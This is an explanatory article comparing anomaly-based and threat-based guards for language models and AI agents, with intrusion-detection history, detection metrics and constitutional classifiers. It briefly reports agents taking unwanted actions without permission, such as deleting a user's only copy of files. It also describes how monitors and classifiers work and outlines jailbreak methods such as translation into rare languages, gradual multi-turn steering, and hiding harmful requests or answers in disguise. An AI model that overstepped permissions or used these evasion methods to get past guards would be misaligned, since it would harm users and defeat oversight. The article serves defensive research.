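# Guarding AI systems by anomaly detection instead of threat detection

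## The two approaches and how detectors are scored

Anomaly detection and threat detection are two ways of deciding when a guard on an AI system should raise an alarm. The system is usually a large language model, a program that learns from a large body of text and answers requests in writing, or an AI agent, a language model that can also use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. The guard is a separate component that inspects the model's inputs, its outputs or what happens in between. Operators install guards because a model's training does not prevent every bad outcome. Some users write jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Other people use prompt injection, planting instructions in web pages or emails that the model will later read, hoping to redirect it. Agents also sometimes do damage when nobody is attacking them.

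Threat detection starts from a description of bad cases and flags whatever matches it. The description can be a list of forbidden phrases, a signature (a fixed pattern that a known attack leaves behind) or a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Anomaly detection starts from a baseline, a sample of behaviour that the operator accepts as normal. The detector builds a statistical model of that sample and flags whatever departs from it, without any description of an attack. A detector that learns only from normal examples is called a one-class detector. Machine-learning papers often call what it looks for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used to build it.

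The two approaches differ most in how they handle input they do not recognise. A threat detector treats it as normal, while an anomaly detector treats it as suspect. Suppose somebody sends a customer-service chatbot a harmful request in a cipher nobody has used before. The threat detector lets it through until someone adds the cipher to its description of threats. The anomaly detector probably flags the request the first time it appears, but it may also flag a harmless complaint written in verse. Guard models are a partial exception because they can generalise to inputs that closely resemble their training examples, but nothing in their training pushes them to flag an input that resembles none of the unsafe examples.

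Both ideas come from computer security. By the early 1980s administrators were logging who had logged in and which files they had opened, and later searching these logs for signs of intruders. Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* described how a program could use statistics to do this. The program builds a profile of each user's ordinary activity, compares new activity with the profile and reports departures from it. The premise is that someone who exploits a system will use it abnormally. For example, an intruder on a stolen account may log in at odd hours and open directories that the owner never visits. The model was not specific to one machine or kind of attack, and many later systems built on it.

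The early system that came out of this work at the research institute SRI International, the Intrusion Detection Expert System, used both approaches, running statistical profiles alongside expert rules for known kinds of intrusion. Signatures later became a mainstay of network security through tools such as Snort, which appeared in 1998 and compares traffic with a library of attack patterns. Older security texts call this approach misuse detection or signature detection. Firewalls instead use written rules that state what is permitted.

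Language models have made the choice between threat detection and anomaly detection relevant again. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual guard models because defenders must keep extending their catalogue of threats, while an attacker needs only one new form of prompt. Their alternative has the same design as Denning's, but uses prompts instead of login records. They build a one-class detector from roughly 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, and it flags any significant deviation as a potential threat.

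### What a guard examines and what follows an alarm

A guard on a language model can examine the prompt, the response, the model's activations and the tool-call trace. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, covers the first three. It defines a guard as a function that takes content and returns either "allow" or "block".

Checking the prompt saves computation, because a blocked prompt never reaches the model, but the guard has to judge the request before anyone knows how the model will respond. Checking the response removes that guesswork, but the model has to write something first. A guard can also use activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. This requires access to the inside of the model, which a company that rents a model through a remote interface does not have.

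A guard for an agent can examine the tool-call trace, which is the record of the tools the agent called, with their inputs and results. It can check one call at a time or the whole sequence. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a classifier that checks each tool call the coding agent makes and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews an agent's whole trajectory for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. Unlike checking single calls, reviewing the whole sequence can catch what statisticians call a collective anomaly, a group of observations that is abnormal as a whole although each member looks normal. For example, reading a file of passwords and uploading a file to an outside server may each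 be a normal step in a backup, but the first followed by the second is suspicious.

When the detector flags something, the guard can block it, ask the user, log it or send it to a human reviewer. Wang and colleagues' scheme blocks by replacing the model's answer with a stock refusal. Claude Code originally asked the user before every command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they are approving. Logging leaves evidence for later without interrupting anyone, but it doesn't prevent anything. A human reviewer can weigh context that a classifier lacks, but reviewers are expensive and may reach the case after the damage is done.

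Real systems combine these responses. When the classifier in Claude Code blocks a call, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to manual approval. OpenAI's monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The choice of response affects how accurate the detector has to be, because a mistaken block stops somebody's work, while a mistaken log entry does almost no harm.

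### Scoring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. An anomaly detector's score measures distance from the baseline. Ganguly and colleagues illustrate this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The simplest score is the straight-line distance between a text's embedding and the average embedding of the safe texts. A better one, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for how the safe texts spread around that average. For a text with embedding x, it is √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where μ is the average of the safe embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how the numbers vary together. A deviation therefore counts for more in directions where safe texts vary little.

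The table below follows an invented detector over 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% |

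Recall, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that concern a harmful case, so at the middle threshold it is 80 out of 125. Only the threshold changes from row to row. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 catches 20 more harmful conversations but adds 36 false alarms. Lowering it further to 0.4 catches only 15 more and adds 135 false alarms.

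This usually happens because the last few harmful cases are the ones that look most like harmless ones, so a threshold low enough to catch them also flags a lot of ordinary traffic. A better detector reduces this tradeoff, but some of it remains unless the detector separates the two groups completely. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of conversations that are harmful. That share is one in ten here, and the same detector's precision falls steeply as it shrinks.

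Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation in which the harmful one has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The 100 harmful and 900 harmless conversations form 90,000 pairs. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.94, so about 84,800 of those pairs are in the right order. In the illustration by Ganguly and colleagues, with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the straight-line distance reaches an AUROC of 0.733 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.944. Both were tested on the same texts, so the gain comes entirely from a better measure of distance.

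The detector in the table has a high AUROC, 0.94, but it still flags 20 per cent of harmless conversations when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of harmful ones. The false positive rate at that threshold is called FPR@95. It is often more useful than AUROC for judging a guard, because AUROC averages over thresholds that no operator would use.

Both measures need harmful examples, which is a particular problem for anomaly detection. An operator who has only normal traffic can still control the false positive rate by setting some of the traffic aside, running the detector on it and placing the threshold where it flags, say, 1 per cent. But the operator cannot tell from normal traffic how many attacks fall below that threshold. Ganguly and colleagues build their detector without harmful examples, but they still use each benchmark's harmful examples to set the threshold for FPR@95. Their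 result shows how well the detector can separate harmful from normal examples, but not that an operator without a collection of attacks would find the right threshold.

The false positive rate also depends on the choice of harmless examples. For each benchmark of harmful text, Ganguly and colleagues take their safe examples from a held-out part of the corpus that supplied the baseline, so their false positive rate describes only familiar kinds of harmless prompts. An anomaly detector would probably struggle with unfamiliar kinds, so a test has to include them deliberately.

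### Unusual, harmful and malicious

The table requires someone to have already sorted the conversations into harmful and harmless. An anomaly detector doesn't do this, because it measures only how unusual a conversation is. A conversation is unusual relative to a baseline, harmful because of its effects, and malicious because of what someone intended. These properties often occur together, but each can occur alone.

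If a chatbot's baseline consists of English conversations, a request in Zulu for a bread recipe is unusual but harmless. A crude detector may still flag it. The request also resembles a known jailbreak technique listed by Wang and colleagues, which is to translate a prompt into a language such as Zulu, where models' safety training tends to be weaker.

An action can cause harm without being unusual or malicious. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes a folder that held the only copy of last month's results. Deleting files is routine in such sessions, and nobody meant to cause a loss. OpenAI reported that it had worked to reduce one model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal, and that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. A missing fact can have the same effect as a forgotten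 instruction. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may let a risky action through when there is too little context about the user's environment to reveal the risk.

Malice without anomaly or harm is easiest to see in attacks that take several turns. Crescendo, one of the attacks in the survey by Wang and colleagues, opens with benign questions and gradually steers the conversation towards a harmful subject. Someone who sends the first question, gets an encyclopaedia-style answer and gives up has acted with bad intent, but the question was ordinary and the exchange caused no harm.

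More often, a malicious prompt does no harm because the model refuses it. Wang and colleagues therefore count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the model produces harmful content. They keep one score for the share of attempts that get past the guard and another for the share that both get past it and draw a harmful response. The system as a whole can do well on the second score even if the guard does poorly on the first.

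Published results do not always distinguish between these properties. Wang and colleagues compute the false positive rate over non-malicious queries, so their measure depends on the intent of the person asking. The classifier in Claude Code targets destructive actions whether or not anyone meant harm. Ganguly and colleagues compare a distribution of safe prompts with a single "harmful" distribution that includes adversarial prompts, toxic content and off-topic queries. Off-topic queries are merely unusual, so a detector that flags one works as its designers intended but prevents no harm. A high score on this mixture is therefore little evidence of how well the detector would perform on the dangerous prompts alone.

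The most worrying attacks for an operator are malicious and harmful but not unusual. Researchers disagree about how common these are. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, because they must deviate from natural language to work. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that ordinary-looking inputs can produce behaviour that serves an attacker, and that it is hard to tell from the prompt alone which ones will. Its examples are jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors (hidden behaviours in a third-party model that stay dormant until a trigger appears). It proposes monitoring the model's computation layer by layer, with a method that is not specific to any one threat.

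The disagreement is partly about where to look. A prompt can look ordinary as text and still push the activations into a state that clean prompts never produce. A detector on the activations might then catch what a detector on the prompt misses. In the disk-space example, even the activations might look normal, since the agent was doing a familiar job in a familiar way.

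## The case for learning normal behaviour

A threat detector can flag only threats that match or resemble what somebody has described. The case for learning normal behaviour starts from the claim that nobody can describe every threat, and that attackers will look for the ones left out.

### Why lists of attacks stay incomplete

Defenders usually add an attack to their list of known threats after someone has used it and it has been noticed. Until then, it works against every system that relies on the list. Defenders can shorten this delay by attacking their own systems and sharing what they find, but they cannot eliminate the delay for techniques that attackers discover first.

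Attackers can also keep trying. If a threat list covers 99 per cent of the techniques an attacker might think of, a technique chosen at random gets through 1 per cent of the time. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and with 300 it is about 95 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure will probably need fewer. Once a technique works, the attacker can reuse it and share it until the defender finds out.

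Marcus Ranum (2005), in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, called the habit of listing attacks "enumerating badness". He wrote that it made sense when there were about 15 well-known ways to break into a network, because an administrator could consider and block each one. Around 1992, by his account, harmful programs began to vastly outnumber legitimate ones. By the time he wrote, a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and some industry analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. He had installed about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer, and he argued that it would be simpler to keep track of those and let nothing else run.

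Two of Ranum's examples come from his own work. A bank wanted to use a device in front of its website to divert known attacks. He persuaded the bank to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses. He reports that the site held up well over the years, but gives no figures. In 1994, he also wrote a firewall that needed a program to search its logs for trouble. The program's first version looked for known signs of trouble. The second discarded entries he knew to be uninteresting and reported the rest, a method he called "artificial ignorance". It turned up errors and operating conditions that he says he would never have thought to look for. Anomaly detection likewise promises to alert operators to problems they had not imagined.

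Ranum, though, proposes a written list of what is permitted, not a statistical model of normal use. His comparison of 75,000 with 30 works because the list of legitimate programs is short. He imagines an executive objecting that a large company could never list all the programs it relies on, and answers that an executive who has no idea what the company's technology is doing should not be in charge of it. That answer is less convincing for a chatbot, because people keep phrasing requests in new ways and nobody can list all the acceptable prompts. But an operator can collect many examples of acceptable prompts and let a program learn what they have in common. This learned baseline extends Ranum's argument to systems whose permitted behaviour is too varied to write down.

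### An early test on system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) tested a learned baseline on ordinary software. They modelled their approach on the immune system, which can recognise foreign material that the body has never met. They found a program's equivalent of the body's "self" in the order of its system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file.

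They watched only programs that run with administrator privileges, because these can do the most damage and have a limited, fairly stable range of behaviour. They recorded only the order of the system calls, ignoring details such as timing and which file a program opened. They worked mostly on sendmail, a program that delivers email on Unix computers. They wrote 112 test messages covering as many normal variations as they could think of, such as long messages, encrypted attachments, forwarding and bounced mail. Delivering these messages produced more than 1.5 million calls.

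The method slides a short window along the record and notes which calls follow which, and at what distance. An example from the paper uses eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. With a window of four, the database stores what comes one, two and three places after each call. Suppose a new run has "open" in place of the second "mmap". The run contains 18 pairs of calls within the window (seven at distance one, six at distance two and five at distance three). Four of them are missing from the database, including one "open" directly after another, so the score is 4/18, or about 22 per cent. In general, a run of L calls, each compared with the next k, contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs.

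For sendmail, with a window of six system calls, the database of normal patterns levelled off at about 1,500 entries, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Unix had about 180 system calls, which allows 180 × 180 × 5 = 162,000 possible entries, so normal behaviour used slightly less than 1 per cent of them. This matters because if normal operation used every possible pattern, nothing the program did could count as abnormal.

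The researchers then ran attacks and compared the traces with the database. They used a separate database for lpr, the printing program that one of the attacks exploits. The results below are for a window of six.

| Trace | What happened | Mismatches | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunsendmailcp | Local user made sendmail add text to a protected file | 95 | 4.1% |
| syslog (four runs) | Overlong log message put the attacker's code into sendmail | 137–470 | 1.5–4.2% |
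| decode | Email to an old address alias altered a file | 24 | 0.3% |
| lprcp | Printing program overwrote a file of the attacker's choice | 12 | 1.4% |
| sm565a | Attack failed because the system had a patch | 36 | 0.4% |
| sm5x | Attack failed because the system had a patch | 157 | 1.7% |
| Forwarding loop | Two accounts forwarded mail to each other endlessly | 58 | 1.8% |

All four successful attacks left traces, although the databases contained no descriptions of attacks. This is good evidence that a baseline can expose attacks its builders did not plan for. However, the attacks scored low compared with ordinary runs of other programs, such as the command that lists files, which scored between about 5 and 32 per cent against sendmail's database. A sendmail process under attack still looked much more like sendmail than like anything else, because most of the exploits were very short and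 the program otherwise did its usual work.

The forwarding loop is a configuration mistake, yet it scored higher than the decode attack and one of the syslog runs. A threshold low enough to catch every attack in the table would also have flagged the loop. An administrator would probably want to know about the loop anyway, but could not have told from the score which of these events was an intrusion.

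The experiment also did not establish a false positive rate. Forrest and colleagues kept generating normal messages and adding any mismatches to the database, so those messages necessarily scored zero. They did not choose a threshold, and they left the study of a regularly used mail server to future work. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later collected normal behaviour from live use as well as artificial tests for *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998).

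Forrest and colleagues said they expected to miss some attacks. In one kind, the attacker exploits a race condition by grabbing a file after a program creates it but before the program restricts access to it. The program makes its normal calls throughout, so there is nothing to detect. They also expected to miss intruders who log in with somebody else's password, since the privileged programs then behave as they would for the account's real owner.

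They also saw an advantage beyond detecting unknown attacks. Each site would build its own database from its own software, settings and habits, so an intrusion that succeeded at one site would not necessarily succeed at another. A list of signatures is usually the same for every customer, so an attacker can buy a copy and rehearse against it. Rehearsing is harder against a baseline built from private traffic.

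### The argument for language models

Ganguly and colleagues make this case for language models using the typical set, an idea from information theory. Suppose you toss a coin 1,000 times, with a 90 per cent chance of heads on each toss. The most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, but it almost never occurs. Nearly every sequence that does occur has close to 900 heads, and these sequences form the typical set. The set contains a tiny share of all possible sequences but accounts for almost all of those that occur.

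Something similar can happen with embeddings. If an embedding consisted of 1,024 independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1, its distance from the average would almost always be close to √1,024 = 32. About 90 per cent of texts would lie in a thin shell between 30.8 and 33.2 from the average, and almost none would lie near the average itself. Ganguly and colleagues report that the distances for 10,000 safe texts closely follow this pattern. They argue that legitimate requests, however varied they look, occupy a fairly concentrated region of the embedding space.

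Training already teaches a model to refuse ordinary harmful requests. Ganguly and colleagues claim that a prompt can get past this training only by deviating from natural language. If they are right, the odd wording an attacker needs also exposes the prompt to an anomaly detector, and the defender does not need to know which odd wording the attacker will choose.

Some researchers try to prepare a detector for unknown threats by training it on artificial outliers. Ganguly and colleagues object that this still requires someone to anticipate the threats, which was the original problem.

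The case for learning normal behaviour depends mainly on the claim that attackers have to leave the region of ordinary language. Safe prompts form a thin shell, but harmful prompts could lie in the same shell. Many high-dimensional distributions have this shape, whatever they describe. Experiments are therefore needed to test the claim about attackers.

### Three premises

The argument needs three things to be true, for system calls and for prompts alike.

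Denning's model rested on the premise that attacks are unusual, and they have to be unusual in the features that the detector measures. The system-call detector ignores which file a program opens, so it cannot distinguish reading a password file from reading a recipe. Gates and Taylor, in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, point out that researchers applied Denning's assumptions about a single computer to networks almost unchanged. Applying them to prompts and agents is a further step, so success with sendmail is weak evidence that they hold there.

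Normal use can be sampled, but the baseline has to cover the variety of legitimate behaviour and contain few attacks, or the detector will learn to accept attacks. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that their detector depends on a well-chosen set of safe examples. The baseline also has to stay valid. The databases that Forrest and colleagues built were specific to a machine's hardware, software version, settings and patterns of use, and their method did not allow for changes in normal behaviour over time. Keeping a baseline valid could be difficult for a chatbot, because its users may start asking about a new subject overnight.

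**A mild response can make false alarms tolerable.** A service that handles a million harmless prompts a day and wrongly flags 1 per cent of them produces 10,000 false alarms a day. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes slowing a program's system calls, and a short delay would usually harm a legitimate program less than a shutdown.

The first premise comes up again under "Whether attacks look unusual", the second under "Whether the behaviour of AI agents is regular enough to model", and the third under "Whether the false alarms can be borne".

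### Turning normality into a score

Counting unfamiliar pairs of system calls works because there are only about 180 different calls. Prompts are too varied to count this way, so a detector needs a score that can compare texts that have never occurred before. Four methods are common, and each specifies what it means for an attack to be unusual.

**Perplexity** measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

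PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

If a language model gives every token in a request a probability of 1/20, the request's perplexity is 20. Strings of random characters score far higher. Filtering by perplexity assumes that normal requests are fluent and attacks are not, so it works against attacks that append gibberish to a prompt but not against fluently worded ones. Its baseline for normal also comes from the model's training text unless the operator retrains the model on local traffic. A request in a language that is rare in that text can therefore score high even if half the operator's customers speak it.

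Because perplexity is an average, a long prompt can hide a short strange passage. For example, if 90 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 20 are followed by 10 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole is exp(0.9 × ln 20 + 0.1 × ln 10,000), or about 37. That is hard to distinguish from the perplexity of a slightly awkward but harmless paragraph. Scoring each short stretch of text separately reduces this problem but gives every harmless prompt more chances to trigger an alarm.

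Mahalanobis distance allows for how features vary together. Suppose an operator records the number of tool calls in each agent session and its length in minutes, then rescales both to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Longer sessions usually contain more calls, and the correlation is 0.9. A session at (2, 2) has many calls and lasts a long time, while one at (2, −2) packs many calls into a very short time. Both are the same ordinary distance from the average, √8, or about 2.8. Their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9, because short sessions rarely contain so many calls.

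Here the covariance matrix Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, so the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) is (a² + b² − 1.8ab)/0.19. For the long session, (2, 2), this gives (8 − 7.2)/0.19 ≈ 4.2, a distance of about 2.1. For the short, busy session, (2, −2), it gives (8 + 7.2)/0.19 = 80, a distance of about 8.9. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 12 per cent of ordinary sessions lie further out than the long session, and practically none lie further out than the short, busy one. A threshold of about 3.0, which would flag 1 per cent of ordinary sessions, would flag (2, −2) but not (2, 2), although each feature taken alone is equally extreme in both.

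The method assumes that normal behaviour forms a single cloud, roughly the shape of an ellipse. If a chatbot's users ask about either cooking or programming, the average lies between the two subjects, and a strange text that lands there looks normal. A related problem is that a text at the exact centre gets a distance of zero, the most normal score possible, even though almost no real text lies there in 1,024 dimensions. A detector based on the typical set would flag distances that are too small as well as too large.

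Estimating the covariance matrix also takes a lot of data. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries. With 1,024 or fewer examples it has no inverse, so the formula does not work without some correction.

**Nearest-neighbour scores** assume nothing about the overall shape of the baseline data. The detector stores the baseline texts and scores a new text by its distance to the k-th closest one. With k = 5, a text scores low if at least five baseline texts are close to it, wherever in the space they lie. This works well for the cooking and programming questions, because a new question on either topic is close to others in its group, while a text that falls in the empty space between the groups is far from both and scores high.

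The method assumes that texts close together in the embedding are similar in the ways that matter, and that the baseline has examples of every legitimate subject. A rare but harmless subject with only two examples will look suspicious when k is 5. Lowering k to 1 fixes this, but then a single attack in the baseline makes every close variant of it look normal. The detector also has to store the baseline and search it for each new text, which takes more work as the baseline grows.

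**A one-class support vector machine** learns a boundary around the baseline. It computes

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

and flags x if the result is negative. Each term measures how close x is to one baseline example xᵢ, and training chooses the weights αᵢ and the cut-off ρ. Most weights come out as zero, so the detector has to store only the examples on or outside the boundary. Ganguly and colleagues fit a boundary of this kind to features that they compute from nearest neighbours.

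The operator has to choose two settings. The first, ν, limits the share of baseline examples that can fall outside the boundary in training. At ν = 0.05, at most 5 per cent fall outside, which roughly indicates the false positive rate on similar traffic. The second, γ, controls how closely the boundary follows the examples. A small γ gives one smooth region that may include some attacks, while a large γ can draw a separate boundary around almost every example and flag most new requests. The method assumes that some setting between these extremes separates normal use from attacks, but the operator cannot confirm this from normal examples alone.

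All four methods also depend on how the operator describes a case in numbers. Abu Zaid (2022), in *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection*, discusses scores that treat a case as anomalous when it lies where the baseline has low probability density, and argues that even a perfect model of that density cannot guarantee good detection. Suppose, for example, that the lengths of normal prompts follow an exponential distribution with an average of 100 words. The density is then about seven times as high at 1 word as at 200 words, so the longer prompt looks more anomalous. If the operator records the logarithm of the length instead, the density is about 27 times as high at 200 words as at 1, and the one-word prompt looks more anomalous. Both densities are exactly right, and they describe the same prompts with the same probabilities.

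## The case for describing threats

An operator who has only normal examples has to guess where attacks will fall. If the operator also knew how attacks are distributed, statistics would supply the best possible detector. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this in 1933, in a result now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For a case x, let p₀(x) be its probability under normal use and p₁(x) its probability under attack. The lemma concerns the likelihood ratio,

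Λ(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x).

A detector that raises an alarm whenever Λ(x) exceeds a fixed threshold has the highest recall of any detector with the same false positive rate.

When the false positive rate has a fixed limit, the choice of which prompts to flag matters. Flagging one kind of prompt raises the false positive rate by the fraction of harmless traffic that is of that kind, and raises the detection rate by the fraction of attacks that are. The best plan is to start with the kinds that catch the most attacks relative to the false positives they add, and to stop at the limit. An anomaly detector uses only p₀, so it can compare the false positives each kind would add but not the attacks each would catch. In the invented example below, two kinds of prompt are equally rare.

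| Kind of prompt | Share of harmless prompts | Share of attacks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 98% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Requests for a recipe in verse | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Questions about purifying a restricted chemical | 1% | 59% | 59 |

A pure anomaly detector has to give the verse recipes and the purification questions the same score, so it must flag both or neither. Flagging both catches 60 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 2 per cent. A detector that uses the likelihood ratio can flag only the purification questions, which catches 59 per cent of attacks and halves the false positive rate to 1 per cent.

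Ranking cases by rarity is the same as ranking them by likelihood ratio only if the attack density p₁ is equal everywhere. An anomaly detector therefore relies on the assumption that attacks are spread evenly over whatever the operator measures. Switching from word counts to their logarithms can reverse the detector's ranking because it changes this assumption: attacks spread evenly over word counts are not spread evenly over the logarithms. The likelihood ratio stays the same in any unit, because changing the unit multiplies both densities by the same factor.

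Nobody knows p₁ exactly, but a classifier can estimate the ratio Λ from examples. If it is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and outputs an accurate probability q that a prompt is harmful, then Λ equals q/(1 − q). For example, a probability of 0.98 gives a ratio of 49. Guard models approximate the Neyman–Pearson test in this way, and the section "Whether the false alarms can be borne" discusses their measured advantage over one-class detectors.

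The lemma assumes that p₁ stays fixed, but attackers have good reason to change it. Someone who learns that the guard flags purification questions can disguise one as an everyday question, which moves attacks from the last row of the table to the first. A classifier trained on last year's attacks then uses the wrong ratio. The lemma limits what any detector can achieve against a known attacker, but it does not guarantee that a particular threat detector will beat a particular anomaly detector on attacks that are new to both.

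### What happened in network security

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors for computer networks while operators ran so few of them. Operators mostly relied on descriptions of known attacks. Machine learning worked well for recommending products, reading printed characters and filtering spam, so the techniques themselves were not the obvious explanation.

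Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning's successes in other fields all involve finding things that resemble earlier examples. A spam filter learns from large numbers of both spam and legitimate messages. An anomaly detector has only normal examples, so it works only if they cover nearly all normal activity. Sommer and Paxson thought this was rarely true of a network, and that machine learning was better suited to finding variations of known attacks.

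They also pointed to the consequences of errors. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing. A spam filter that misses a message causes mild annoyance, so its makers can set the threshold to protect legitimate mail. In intrusion detection, both kinds of error are a problem, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed intrusion can do serious damage.

Normal network traffic is also far more varied than people expect. The amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs on one network can vary widely within minutes, even without an attack. Averages over hours or days are steadier, but an operator who uses them may miss a short attack.

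Even when an alarm is accurate, the operator must still work out whether the unusual event is bad. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the semantic gap. The answer often depends on local policy. A university may tolerate file-sharing software that a bank forbids, though the traffic looks the same in both places. A signature avoids much of this gap because whoever wrote it has already decided what a match means.

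Finally, researchers could hardly tell whether their detectors worked. Organisations are reluctant to share real traffic because it contains private information. The best-known public test datasets dated from the late 1990s, and Sommer and Paxson considered them no longer adequate for any current study.

Their argument is based on experience with networks, not a controlled comparison, and some parts apply to language models better than others. Normal use of a general chatbot is at least as varied as normal network traffic, and realistic test data is still scarce because companies keep conversations private. The semantic gap may be narrower for language models. A detector in 2010 typically worked with quantities such as packet sizes and connection times, which reveal little about a user's intent. Embeddings represent some of a prompt's meaning, and an operator can ask a language model to read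 a flagged conversation and explain it. But that model needs some idea of what counts as harmful, so the operator is again relying on a description of threats.

### Describing harm instead of attacks

Ranum's complaint about enumerating badness applies to lists of attacks. A threat description can instead specify the harm to prevent and leave open how an attacker might ask for it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built guard models this way from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that lists categories of harmful and harmless content. Their example for chemical weapons classifies acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals as harmful, and common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry as harmless.

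A language model without safety training then writes requests that span these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and they prompt a model to invent further attacks. They add harmless text from contractors and use all of this to train two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other estimates, after each token the main model writes, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through. The researchers use known attacks only to vary the requests, while the written categories define what counts as harmful.

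Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. Roughly 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on the task. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that obtained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which made it impractical to deploy.

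An improved version refused less often, but it still raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry. It also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The researchers tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text transformations absent from the training examples. The guarded model refused over 95 per cent of them, while the same model without classifiers refused 14 per cent. This is good evidence that a description of harm can cover disguises it doesn't list. However, all the attempts concerned ten questions about chemical weapons, so they tested only a harm that the constitution named.

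Two other projects also support describing threats. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes small add-ons that steer a model away from harmful answers. Add-ons trained on successful and thwarted jailbreaks generalised poorly to unseen ones, so the researchers switched to synthetic documents derived from written principles. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available guard model, also learns from examples generated from a constitution. Of its roughly 1.26 million training and test prompts, 48 per cent are harmless but close to a forbidden category. These near misses teach the classifier to separate harmless prompts from forbidden ones, whereas a one-class detector can learn from them only that they are normal.

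### The second generation

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the first classifiers. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a harmless-looking computer program and ask the model to reassemble them. The attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical ingredients "food flavourings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that was not shown the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with its prompt.

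This was about 50 per cent more expensive to run, so they put a cheaper check in front. Their final system uses a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the main model has already computed. At each token t the probe calculates

zₜ = w·ψₜ + b,

where ψₜ contains activations from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high z indicates harm. In training, the researchers averaged z over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not raise an alarm by itself.

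Cunningham and colleagues also had to train the probe with labels that apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent probability of harm throughout the shared opening. They gave more weight to the tokens where the probe's estimate of harm was highest, so it can rate the opening as harmless and change its estimate later.

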